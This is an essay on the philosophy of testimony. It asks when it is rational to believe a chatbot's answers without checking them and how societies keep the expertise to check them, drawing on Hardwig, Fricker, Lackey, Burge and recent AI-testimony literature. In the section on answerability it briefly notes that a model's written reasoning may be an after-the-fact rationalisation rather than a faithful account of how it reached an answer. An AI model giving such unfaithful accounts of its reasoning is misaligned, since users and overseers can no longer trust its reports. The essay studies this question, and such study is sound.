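# When it is rational to believe what an AI says, and how societies could keep the skills to check it

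## What testimony, deference and checking are

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies beliefs people hold on someone else's word. For example, a traveller may believe a stranger's directions to a hotel, a child may believe a teacher about when a war ended, and a juror may believe a witness. Philosophers ask what makes some of these beliefs reasonable. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) traces the problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

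Much of the advice people now receive comes from AI systems, especially chatbots, which are programs that reply in ordinary prose to almost any question. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said that 1.2 billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a November report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Any of them can ask about drug doses, tenancy law or number theory and get an answer that only a specialist could assess. When the health policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 US adults in May, 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information, and the confident majority may have overestimated their ability.

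### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Testimony is any statement, spoken or written, that invites belief on the word of its source. A pharmacist's remark, an encyclopedia entry and a line in a railway timetable all qualify. Some philosophers want a narrower definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes C. A. J. Coady's, which requires that the statement be evidence for what it asserts and that the speaker have the competence or credentials to make it truly. Critics reply that a man can testify that human beings spontaneously combust all the time, even if his listener knows he is unreliable on the subject and so has no reason to believe him. The wide definition is useful when a source's reliability is in dispute, because it lets a statement count as testimony without settling that dispute first.

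A belief is justified when a person holds it on adequate grounds, whether or not it is true. A patient who accepts a careful doctor's diagnosis is justified, even if the diagnosis later proves mistaken. A gambler who simply feels certain that a horse will win is not justified, even if it does win. So finding out whether an AI's answer was correct does not by itself settle whether believing that answer was rational.

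Knowledge requires more than a true belief held for good reasons. In an example of Sanford Goldberg's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Wilma believes a story from her friend Fred, who has always been reliable. This time Fred made the story up, but by luck it is true. Wilma was not careless and her belief is correct, yet she does not seem to know that the story is true. A user who has good reason to rely on a chatbot is in much the same position when its answer is a guess that happens to be right.

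A defeater is a reason that cancels a justification, either by showing that the claim is false or by showing that the source is unreliable. Goldman describes a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears someone nearby calling out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he or she looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions may still be correct, but the driver no longer has that reason to believe them. If the driver instead saw a blue van when the speaker announced a red Ford, the driver would have reason to think the description was false and would also know what had passed.

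A defeater need not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, due to Jennifer Lackey, in which an eye doctor wrongly warns a woman that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and believes it is there. Her belief is true and her eyes are working, but she is not justified because she had good reason to doubt them. Further information can defeat a defeater. If she had learned that the doctor had read the wrong label, she could have gone back to believing her eyes.

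Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a source reliable before believing it (reductionism) or may believe it until a reason for doubt turns up (anti-reductionism). Both camps accept that the belief is unjustified if a reason for doubt (a defeater) goes unanswered.

### Deference and verification

Deference is believing a claim because a source says so, without settling it by one's own reasoning. A student who follows a teacher's proof and sees that each step is right has learned the theorem from the teacher but has not deferred, and would go on believing it if the teacher turned out to be a fraud. A student who copied down only the result has deferred, and would have to reconsider it in that case.

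Consulting a source, using a tool and trusting a source are distinct from deference, though each can look like it when people use AI systems. Consulting is asking, and a person can ask without believing the answer. Someone who gets a list of possible causes of a symptom from a chatbot and takes it to a doctor as a list of questions has consulted the chatbot and deferred, if at all, to the doctor. Using a tool means getting something done with it, which may not require believing its output. A writer who has a chatbot shorten a letter and then reads the result has not taken the chatbot's word for anything. Tools can call for deference too, since a nurse who reads 39.2 on a thermometer and believes it is deferring to the thermometer in the relevant sense. Trust is an attitude towards a source and can last for years across many claims, whereas deference concerns one claim at a time. A woman may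 trust her brother deeply but believe nothing he says about cars, and she may believe a bus timetable without trusting it in a way that would make her feel betrayed if the bus were late.

Acting on advice is also different from believing it, since people often act on advice they think only might be right. Surveys tend not to separate the two. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. These numbers are small, and they don't show how many of the 30 believed the chatbot and how many just thought the advice was harmless enough to try.

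Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a claim is true without relying on the word of the source that made it. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure does not count, because that still relies on the chatbot's word. A person who asks a pharmacist has checked the chatbot's claim, but has done so by deferring to the pharmacist. Laypeople do most of their checking this way, by relying on one source to test another.

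Investigating a source is easy to confuse with checking what the source said. Goldman points out that a juror who did not see the crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. This gives the juror reasons to defer to the witness, or reasons not to, but it does not establish who committed the crime.

### Why experts have to defer as well

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that no one, however well trained or careful, can do without deference. Suppose that A has evidence for a claim, *p*, and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe *p* too, though of an odd kind, because they are reasons about A. They show that A has done the necessary work and knows what he or she is talking about, but they add nothing to the case for *p* itself.

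Anyone who thinks in probabilities will object to that last step, because learning that a competent person believes *p* should raise B's confidence in *p*, as evidence ordinarily does. Hardwig anticipates this objection, and little in his argument depends on the word "evidence". The rest of the argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's, so that if A turns out to have had none, B's give no support to *p*.

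B's belief can be rational even if B has never carried out the inquiry, lacks the talent ever to do so, and cannot judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig says he believes in relativity, though he failed to master first-year calculus and cannot read the books that support the belief. If beliefs like this were irrational, a very large share of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. That seems absurd. People who instead followed Kant's maxim to think for oneself on every subject would have crude, untested opinions on nearly all of them, because they would be replacing other people's long inquiries with their own short ones.

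Scientists also have to rely on other people's word, even within their own disciplines. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s on short-lived "charmed" particles, with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups, which went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made any revisions to theory that the result called for, while most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig adds that scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems "fishy". Either people can know things through others, without having the evidence themselves,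 or in cases like this one only the community as a whole knows the result.

Everyone defers, so the remaining question is when they should. Hardwig names several conditions under which a layperson may or must decline to defer. Sometimes there is no way to find out who the experts are. Sometimes the best experts disagree, and the layperson has to suspend belief or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis. And sometimes there is reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. This matters more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and need not care about the speaker's motives.

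Goldman objects that Hardwig leaves the layperson's reliance on experts "blind". The word comes from a later paper of Hardwig's and fits poorly with his 1985 formula, which requires B, the layperson, to have good reasons for relying on A, the expert. But Hardwig also says that people who cannot follow an expert's reasons cannot tell whether this really is an expert, beyond catching the more obvious quacks, so it is hard to see where B's good reasons would come from. B can ask other experts, but then has to rely on them too. Goldman himself thinks that what a hearer learns about a speaker can make an enormous difference. A sophisticated mathematical statement from a passer-by deserves belief if the hearer knows the passer-by to be a mathematics professor, but hardly does if the passer-by is a nine-year-old.

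### A patient, an endoscopist and a mathematician

How far someone can check an AI's answer depends heavily on who they are and what they ask. For example, a patient who takes one medicine every day and has just bought another might ask a chatbot whether the two can be taken together, and be told that they can. Asking a chatbot about health is ordinary. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% said they use them for information about treatments. Nearly half of these health users called the information extremely or very helpful, though a wrong answer can seem helpful too.

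The patient can check that the chatbot has the right drug names and doses, read the leaflets in the two boxes, and ring a pharmacist, but the last two mean taking somebody else's word. The patient cannot weigh the trials and laboratory work that show how one drug affects the other in the body. Trying the combination could be dangerous, and an uneventful week would not rule out a harm that is rare or slow.

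An endoscopist looking for polyps has much more evidence. Polyps are small growths on the lining of the bowel, some of which turn into cancer over the years, and the endoscopist searches for them with a camera on a flexible tube. An image reader, a program trained on pictures from earlier examinations, analyses the live video and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist can then rinse the spot and view it from another angle. If the endoscopist removes the growth, a pathologist can examine it under a microscope. Nobody can give the same attention to every stretch of bowel where no box appears, and a polyp that both the endoscopist and the program missed will be found only at a later examination, if at all. The endoscopist also cannot trace why the program did or did not draw a box.

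The third person is a mathematician who hears that a theorem has a machine-checked proof. A person or an AI writes such a proof in a formal language, which is exact enough for a computer program to confirm that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A mathematician who believes the theorem only because they heard this is deferring to whoever told them. They can do better by running the checking program on another computer. They also need to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, because the program can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A human reader has to judge whether that statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

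If the proof runs to many thousands of lines, the mathematician will not be able to read and follow it all, and nobody could repeat by hand every operation the computer performed. The mathematician therefore still relies to some extent on software and hardware, but no longer has to trust the AI that found the proof. The patient has no comparable alternative, because a working knowledge of pharmacology takes years to acquire and the patient wants an answer tonight.

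### Two questions

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, start from Hardwig's argument and ask when, and on what basis, people should trust information from AI systems. For a single claim, the question is when it is rational to believe what an AI says without checking it. They also warn that human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete, and that badly designed systems could weaken people's abilities. That raises a second question, which no individual can answer alone, of how a society can make sure, over decades, that it still has people who are able to check.

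If it were never rational to defer to an AI, rational people would check everything and so stay in practice. Checking skills are at risk because deferring is often sensible. The reason it is sensible also determines which skills society needs to keep. Hardwig observes that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A patient relies on a pharmacist, who relies on a reference work, whose editors rely on trials that somebody ran and somebody else could criticise. If the patient's belief in a chatbot's answer is justified only while such critics exist, society has to keep training pharmacologists who can find the error in a trial. If a long record of correct answers is enough, society may need only people who can record the results honestly, which is a smaller task, though they would still need some way to tell which answers were correct.

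## Whether an AI's statement counts as testimony

If testimony is any statement that invites belief on the word of its source, a chatbot's answer about two medicines is testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people accept AI systems' factual statements as testimony but dismiss the same systems' statements about their own inner states.

Most philosophers of testimony require more of the source. Iizuka (2024) notes in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that some require speakers to believe what they say, some require an intention to inform, and some require responsibility for the statement. If a chatbot fails these conditions, the usual reasons for believing other people may not apply to it.

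### Belief, intention and answerability

Philosophers who think testimony requires belief usually see testimony as passing knowledge from one mind to another, and speakers can't pass on knowledge they don't have. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that machines do not have beliefs in the full sense. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) take up his argument in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*. According to the argument, a person can believe one thing and say another without anything being wrong with their mind, but a machine that outputs something other than what it has stored has broken down. This fits chatbots badly, because a chatbot asked to argue that the Earth is flat will produce false sentences while working as its makers intended. The example weakens one reason for being sure that a chatbot believes nothing, though it doesn't prove that the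 chatbot believes the Earth is round.

Most writers on the subject also assume that chatbots have no intentions, but Cappelen and Dever are more open to the idea that they do. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they argue that we credit people with meaning things because this helps to explain the complicated ways people act. We don't need to do the same for a calculator, because its circuits explain everything we want to know about it. Advanced AI systems also act in complicated ways, and their microstructure explains little of what they do. Cappelen and Dever concede that this doesn't prove that AI systems can perform speech acts such as asserting or promising.

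Testimony may not require an intention to inform. The poet Sylvia Plath kept diaries without directly intending anyone to read them, but readers can still learn from them. Jennifer Lackey uses the diaries to support a definition with two alternatives. Someone testifies that *p* by an act of communication if they reasonably intend its content to convey *p*, or if others can reasonably take it as conveying *p*. A chatbot's answer seems to satisfy the second alternative. According to Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Lackey nevertheless excludes machines because she holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have desires and motives.

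The remaining issue is answerability. Speakers are answerable for a statement if other people can properly demand their reasons and blame them when the reasons are bad. Sanford Goldberg, who devised the story of Wilma and Fred, treats this as the difference between a speaker and an instrument. He says that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but never the computer. A chatbot will offer reasons if asked and apologise for mistakes, but Marchal and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact rather than a faithful record of how it reached its answer. People also rationalise, but a pharmacist who does so can lose their licence, whereas any penalty for a chatbot's mistake falls on a company or the user.

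### Fake testimony

The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker regards AI testimony as fake. *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015) applied the word to recorded station announcements and automated telephone messages, which sound like a live person making statements. *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023) extended it to Siri, satnav voices and ChatGPT. Fricker argues that these systems achieve their makers' aims by mimicking an intentional act of communication, but that no such act takes place.

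This rests on a theory of telling in which a speaker who tells someone that *p* offers her word, and a hearer who accepts it is committed to thinking that the speaker knows *p*. So people can properly offer their word only on what they know, and being reliable is not enough. On this theory, a chatbot does not meet its conditions because it has no word to offer and, if it has no beliefs, no knowledge either.

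Fricker's view is less hostile to AI than the word "fake" suggests. She accepts that a traveller who discovers that the station voice is automated keeps her grounds for believing the announcement. Unlike a forged banknote, which loses its value once detected, the announcement is as useful as before, because the traveller can count on the railway to have connected the voice to the right timetable. In her 2023 talk, Fricker left open how far the difference in kind affects how people learn from these sources.

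### Speakers who do not believe what they say

To test the idea that speakers must know what they say, Lackey imagines a devout creationist who teaches in a primary school (*Learning from Words*, 2008). The teacher thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it. The pupils believe her, and they seem to come to know something she does not.

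In another of Lackey's cases, retold on the blog *sotto voce*, a woman called Bertha has a brain injury that makes her mistake one animal for another but still name each correctly. For instance, she takes a deer for a horse but tells people it is a deer. A companion who does not know about the injury, and has always found her right about animals, seems able to learn from her that a deer is nearby. In *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015), a reply to Fricker, Lackey concludes that the speaker's reliability matters, not the speaker's knowledge.

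Fricker can answer that the pupils and the companion do learn something, but not by properly taking a speaker's word, because they wrongly assume that the speaker knows. This saves her account of telling, but she then concedes that one can gain knowledge from a source that has none, which is what a chatbot's user most wants to know. I think Lackey's cases make it hard to insist that the source must believe what it says. In one respect a well-tested chatbot is a better source than Bertha, because her accuracy is a fluke of her injury.

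The teacher's pupils depend on the knowledge of the biologists whose work reached her through books. A chatbot may not pass on the knowledge of the people who wrote its training text in the same way. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of what people say better than it preserves who said it, where it came from and what would count against it. For example, a chatbot might repeat the common advice that two drugs are safe together but omit the exception for people with kidney disease. The people who wrote the training text also did not intend to tell the patient anything.

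### The testimony gap

Lackey's unbelieving speakers are still people, so others can call them to account. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine cannot testify because nobody can call it to account. They begin with what ethicists call the responsibility gap. When a machine does harm, the machine can't be to blame, and perhaps nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame either.

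Sparrow and Flenady start from the premise that machines cannot be moral agents, which most writers on AI ethics accept for various reasons. Their own reason is that blaming someone makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We tell remorse from irritation partly by a person's face and tone of voice, and a machine that looks like a filing cabinet gives us no such cues. Sparrow and Flenady say that readers who reject this explanation can still follow the rest of the argument if they accept that machines are not moral agents.

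The next premise is the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action. A person who asserts that a pipe is copper commits to giving reasons if challenged, accepting what follows (that the pipe conducts electricity) and rejecting what is incompatible (that it is aluminium). The speaker must also be ready to act accordingly. Brandom describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without understanding the sentence, because the child has no idea of grabbing a favourite toy and running.

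Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything, because assertion is an action for which the speaker is responsible and machines cannot be responsible for their actions. They conclude that a machine's outputs are not testimony, and are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine. They think we rarely notice this because a manufacturer, a regulator or some other person has nearly always vouched for the machine before we use it.

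The argument may use "responsible" in two senses. The premise about moral agency ties responsibility to blame, remorse and punishment, while Brandom's theory ties it to backing up what one says. Perhaps a system could give reasons for its claims, and withdraw any it couldn't defend, without being capable of remorse or open to blame and punishment. Sparrow and Flenady reply that ChatGPT may report that red things are coloured, but it cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. A driverless car does stop at red lights, so their reply has to rest on responsibility alone. It will not persuade someone who thinks that a commitment to give reasons needs no capacity for remorse.

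The claim that unvouched outputs are worthless as evidence is harder to defend. Brandom discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two go together reliably, but the listener can't treat the parrot as having made a claim. Sparrow and Flenady say that the listener, not the parrot, is then responsible for the belief. That may be so, but a squawk that supports a true and well-founded belief is not worthless as evidence. They also allow that when someone of sound judgment has observed a machine's reliability for a long time, that can be enough to justify vouching for it. So if the argument succeeds, it shows that nobody can hold an AI to account for what it says, but not that the AI's output is no reason to believe anything.

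They are more persuasive about the people who vouch for the machines. A doctor who signs off on an AI's diagnosis answers for it, even with no way to check it. Holding the doctor responsible may then be unjust, and "the machine said so" excuses the doctor without justifying the diagnosis. Communities can decide who is qualified to vouch for which machines and revise those decisions later, as judges revise precedents. Sparrow and Flenady think such decisions can only hide the gap.

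### Instruments, technology and AI-testimony

If chatbots are not testifiers, perhaps they are instruments. Goldberg distinguishes beliefs based on an instrument's read-out from beliefs based on a speaker's testimony. According to Ernest Sosa, a belief based on a read-out is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has some basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or another person's recommendation.

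Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories of this kind suit fuel gauges and indicator lights. They cover whether the device works and whether the user has read it correctly, but do little to address the content of a sentence, which might be misleading or sexist. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs acquired from a nonhuman source that communicates in natural language.

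Freiman's later concept of "AI-testimony" is more exact, and has three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
- An AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
- The user experiences the output much as he or she would experience a human being's testimony.

A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction fails the second condition, as does a phone that reads out a text message from one's brother. The third condition is a matter of degree, since talking to a humanoid robot resembles talking to a person more than typing to a chatbot does. AI-testimony does not require the AI to have intentions, and Freiman leaves responsibility and trust with the people and institutions behind the system.

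It is unclear how much this helps. The box that an image reader draws around a possible polyp meets the first two conditions but is hardly like being told something by a colleague. If the manufacturer added a voice that said "possible polyp", the output would become AI-testimony, but the program would miss just as many polyps and the endoscopist would have the same reasons to rely on it. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, argues that AI output can simply count as testimony, so no separate category is needed.

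Iizuka suggests looking at the hearer instead. A person who sees a clock showing six seconds past 1:55 usually concludes that it is about 1:55, interpreting the reading rather than taking it at face value. We sometimes treat people the same way. A doctor whose patient admits to ten drinks a week may assume the true figure is higher. In Iizuka's terms, the doctor regards the patient as an instrument. A chatbot's user can take an answer at face value or treat it as a reading to interpret, whatever the chatbot is.

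### Treating an AI as if it were a testifier

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, doubts that new categories such as AI-testimony answer any of the questions people have about AI. They can also leave out cases that matter. Suppose a student generates several essays with chatbots and hands in the best one. The professor recognizes the cheating but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. The professor seems to have learned from an AI, but this may not count as AI-testimony because a human chose the essay.

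Bell's alternative is to model AIs as testifiers, reasoning about them as if they were human speakers without claiming that they are. The method draws on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. One starts with features that the human and the AI share, such as a track record, or reasoning that outsiders can't follow. One then asks whether, in the human case, those features explain the matter in question, such as whether a layperson ought to defer. If they do, and no known difference between humans and AIs undermines that explanation, the same conclusion applies to the AI.

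Bell illustrates this with work by Amber Ross, who adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. One condition is that the laypeople have not done the expert's reasoning themselves. Translated directly to AI, the condition would be that no person or transparent program has performed the AI's task. But this would let people defer to the AI on a trivial task that nobody had bothered to do, even if they could easily check the answer. The modeller then has to return to the human case to find what the translation left out.

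The method works only where the differences between humans and AIs are irrelevant. Bell lists several, including sincerity, intentional states and having something to lose from a mistake, and says they do not seem to affect an expert's function of supplying knowledge. Having something to lose probably does affect it, because experts who fear for their reputations take more care. Bell's method can account for this because the modeller can change the imagined human. Suppose nobody could sue, sack or embarrass a pharmacist, but the pharmacist had still been right 99 times out of 100. That pharmacist would be worth believing, though a sensible patient would want to see the record first.

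### What a witness can give and a thermometer cannot

Some philosophers, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think that the justification for believing a speaker comes from the relationship between speaker and hearer. On this assurance view, as Álvarez and Espinosa describe it, a speaker guarantees the truth of what they say, and this gives the hearer a reason for belief that is not evidence. It is a little like the reason we have to count on someone who has made us a promise. A speedometer can't promise anything, so its owner has no cause to feel betrayed when it fails, whereas a patient can reproach a doctor who misses a common disease.

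If the assurance view is right, an AI cannot give people the kind of reason that a human speaker gives. But Lackey raises the problem of eavesdroppers. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, and a stranger in the queue overhears. The pharmacist has not assured the stranger of anything, yet the stranger seems to have just as good a reason to believe the claim. The stranger just has no right to complain if the pharmacist was wrong. This suggests that the justification comes mainly from the pharmacist's reliability, while the assurance determines who is to blame.

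Assurance can still bear on reliability. Paul Faulkner argues that speakers who know that others depend on them, and who would suffer socially for letting them down, are more likely to tell the truth. This gives the hearer evidence of reliability that a thermometer can't provide about itself. A thermometer's user needs evidence from another source, such as a calibration certificate, and so does a chatbot's user.

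As evidence, an assurance is only as good as the work behind it. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people need to hear what others say as assertions, because most of it is hard to verify. A pharmacist who reads out a chatbot's answer as their own gives the patient someone to blame, but may not have made the answer any more likely to be true. If the pharmacist looks up the drugs first, the patient also gets a check on the answer.

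A colleague can assure the mathematician that the proof passed the checking program, and the mathematician can blame that colleague if nobody ran the program. The endoscopist writes the report, and so gives the patient an assurance and cannot shift the blame to the box on the screen. The patient who asks only a chatbot about the two medicines may find that nobody will take responsibility for the reply. That patient then needs evidence that such replies are usually right before believing this one, unless people are entitled to believe a chatbot by default.

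## Whether trust in an AI must be earned first

Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have disagreed about whether people may believe one another by default. David Hume thought we must learn from experience to rely on testimony. DuVall's (2026) master's thesis at Colorado State University, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, quotes Hume's remark that our confidence comes from the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, thought that trust comes first. He held that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe others, and to have some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

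Reductionists follow Hume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states their principle, a hearer is justified in believing a statement if and only if two conditions hold:

- The hearer has positive reasons to think the statement reliable, and these reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony.
- The hearer has no undefeated defeater.

Anti-reductionists follow Reid and drop the first condition. They think hearers have a right to believe what they are told until they have a reason to doubt it.

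Both principles concern the hearer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that claims about what speakers must do do not settle this dispute. So even if a chatbot is not a proper testifier, we can ask whether its user needs positive reasons before believing it.

### How much evidence a hearer can gather

Reductionism gets its name from the idea that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. Suppose a man says he has bought a puppy. His friend hears him say it, remembers that people have usually been right about such things, and infers that he has a puppy.

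Global reductionists think the friend needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody can get this evidence without relying on testimony. To find out whether Alice told the truth, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and to find out whether Bill is reliable, may have to ask Carly. The hearer either comes back to Alice or needs yet another person. Coady also objected that people check too little for themselves. To get first-hand evidence that testimony about history, medicine and biology is reliable, a person would have to confirm a great many facts in each subject, and nobody has the time.

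Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, thinks testimony is too mixed a category to judge reliable as a whole. People are usually right about what music they like, but less often about politics. AI answers are similarly mixed. Magnus (2025) notes in *On trusting chatbots* that how often a chatbot is right depends on the model, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. A patient who believes an answer about two medicines because "AI is usually right" is relying on too broad a premise.

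Local reductionists instead ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. This avoids Coady's circle, because the friend can go round and see the puppy. But three-year-olds seem justified in believing their parents, even though they haven't lived long enough to check what their parents say. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel also seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger or how honest people in that city are. Some psychological research also suggests that adults are poor at spotting false statements, although other researchers disagree.

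Reductionists reply to these cases. Goldman suggests that a child's earliest conversations are mostly about things in view. When someone mentions a cat, the child sees the cat and sees the speaker looking at it, which gives the child evidence that people talk about what they are in a position to know. Tim Kenyon argues that the traveller can draw on the context. For example, someone who lives nearby probably knows the streets and has little to gain by misleading a visitor.

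A chatbot's user has less of this evidence, because they can't see the chatbot looking at anything and may not know which questions it is in a position to answer. DuVall adds that people sometimes decline to answer when they don't know, which makes the answers they do give more credible. Chatbots also sometimes say that they don't know, so DuVall's claim that a language model always responds is too strong, but a user can't assume that a chatbot will say so whenever it should.

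Fricker wants hearers to ask why a speaker said something, and to believe the speaker if the best explanation is that he or she is sincere and competent. DuVall argues that users can't do this with a language model, which has no tone of voice, no bearing and no obvious motive either to lie or to be honest. A model might therefore be trustworthy without users being able to tell. But DuVall overlooks explanations that don't involve motives. If a model has answered thousands of similar questions correctly, the best explanation of its next answer is probably that its training left it with the right information.

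### The charge of gullibility

Fricker objects that anti-reductionists license gullibility. Someone who comes across an anonymous blog may have no particular reason to doubt what the blogger says, but hardly seems justified in believing it. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook containing a report, apparently in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The person who finds it has no evidence that the aliens are unreliable, but also has no idea whether aliens tell the truth or whether the notebook is a diary or a novel, so it would be irrational to believe the story.

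Some anti-reductionists respond that hearers must also stay alert for signs of unreliability. DuVall doubts that this helps with language models. We can often ask ourselves whether we would have reached the same belief as a human speaker, but we can't do this with a model. DuVall also suggests that knowing a model generates words according to their probability might always defeat our justification for believing what it says.

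This last suggestion is unconvincing, because a pharmacist's answer comes from the firing of neurons, and nobody thinks that this alone is a reason to doubt it. Losing tone of voice may not matter much either, if people are bad at reading it. More seriously, a patient who knows no pharmacology will find a false answer about two drugs no odder than a true one, so staying alert will catch few mistakes.

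Smith (2023) objects to anti-reductionism for a different reason, arguing that people can't help drawing on their memories, experiences and other beliefs when they accept what someone says. If he is right, hardly anybody believes a chatbot just because it said something. The patient has probably seen it get other things right, or knows people who use it, and we should ask how good those reasons are for trusting it.

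### Whether default trust extends to a trained model

An anti-reductionist can trust strangers by default without extending the same trust to chatbots. It depends on what justifies the default.

Reid's justification does not extend easily to language models. A model has no natural honesty, and any tendency it has to produce true answers comes from text and feedback chosen by its makers, who also want to make money. Nor does a model become reliable just because honest people wrote much of its training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that this history supports a model's answers only if the corrections that kept the original testimony accurate survive the training. Somebody has to test the model to find out whether they have. Our sense of when to distrust a speaker also developed among human beings, so it may not work as well on a model.

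The philosopher Tyler Burge offered a broader justification in 1993. Under his Acceptance Principle, people may accept whatever they understand and someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign that it came from a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings form mostly true beliefs and correct their mistakes.
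3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

Further evidence can override each sign. The argument does not mention human beings, and Graham says it would apply equally to a Martian or "an intelligent blob".

The obvious objection is that rational beings sometimes lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever the speaker's personal interests. Lying may be a sensible way to pursue those interests, but it goes against this function. A hearer without special grounds for suspicion can presume that the speaker isn't lying.

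Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, and it can keep rabbits alive even if most of its alarms are false. Much of what people tell each other also comes from perception, and Burge had given up the claim that perception must be reliable by nature. If Graham is right, people are reliable speakers because of contingent facts about human life that may not hold for a chatbot.

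Chatbots also cast doubt on Burge's first step. A rational source, for Burge, has beliefs and intentions and deals with the world. If a chatbot is such a source, his argument covers it, as it would cover the Martian. If it isn't, then intelligible text can come from a source that isn't rational in this sense, and anyone who knows that a chatbot wrote the text can no longer treat its intelligibility as a sign of a rational author. The people who wrote the training text were rational, but perhaps none of them ever asserted the particular sentence the chatbot produced.

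Burge also thinks a belief has this default entitlement if it comes from an ability that is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which the ability developed. The entitlement continues when conditions change, as long as the person has no reason to think they have changed. So someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a website and thinks a pharmacist wrote it may keep the entitlement. The patient who opened the chatbot knows that no person is answering, so they may have lost it. This could be different for children who learn to talk partly from chatbots, because chatbots would be part of the conditions in which their ability developed.

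Burge later withdrew his early claim that testimony could justify a belief without any support from experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to think this claim was a large mistake, because hearers first have to perceive the words. He kept the Acceptance Principle and, as Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, the claim that it has a basis in reason.

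### Burge on computer proof

Burge also considered what people may believe on the basis of a computer's output. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all, a calculation too long for anyone to follow step by step. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that belief in the theorem therefore depends on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results, which would make the computer check something like an experiment.

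Burge disagreed in a 1998 paper, *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. He compared Appel and Haken's program to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember proving an earlier step and carry on without first testing whether their memory is reliable. Burge thought that people could rely on the program in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning for them. They would not need evidence that the machine was working before they trusted it, though evidence of a malfunction would be a reason to stop.

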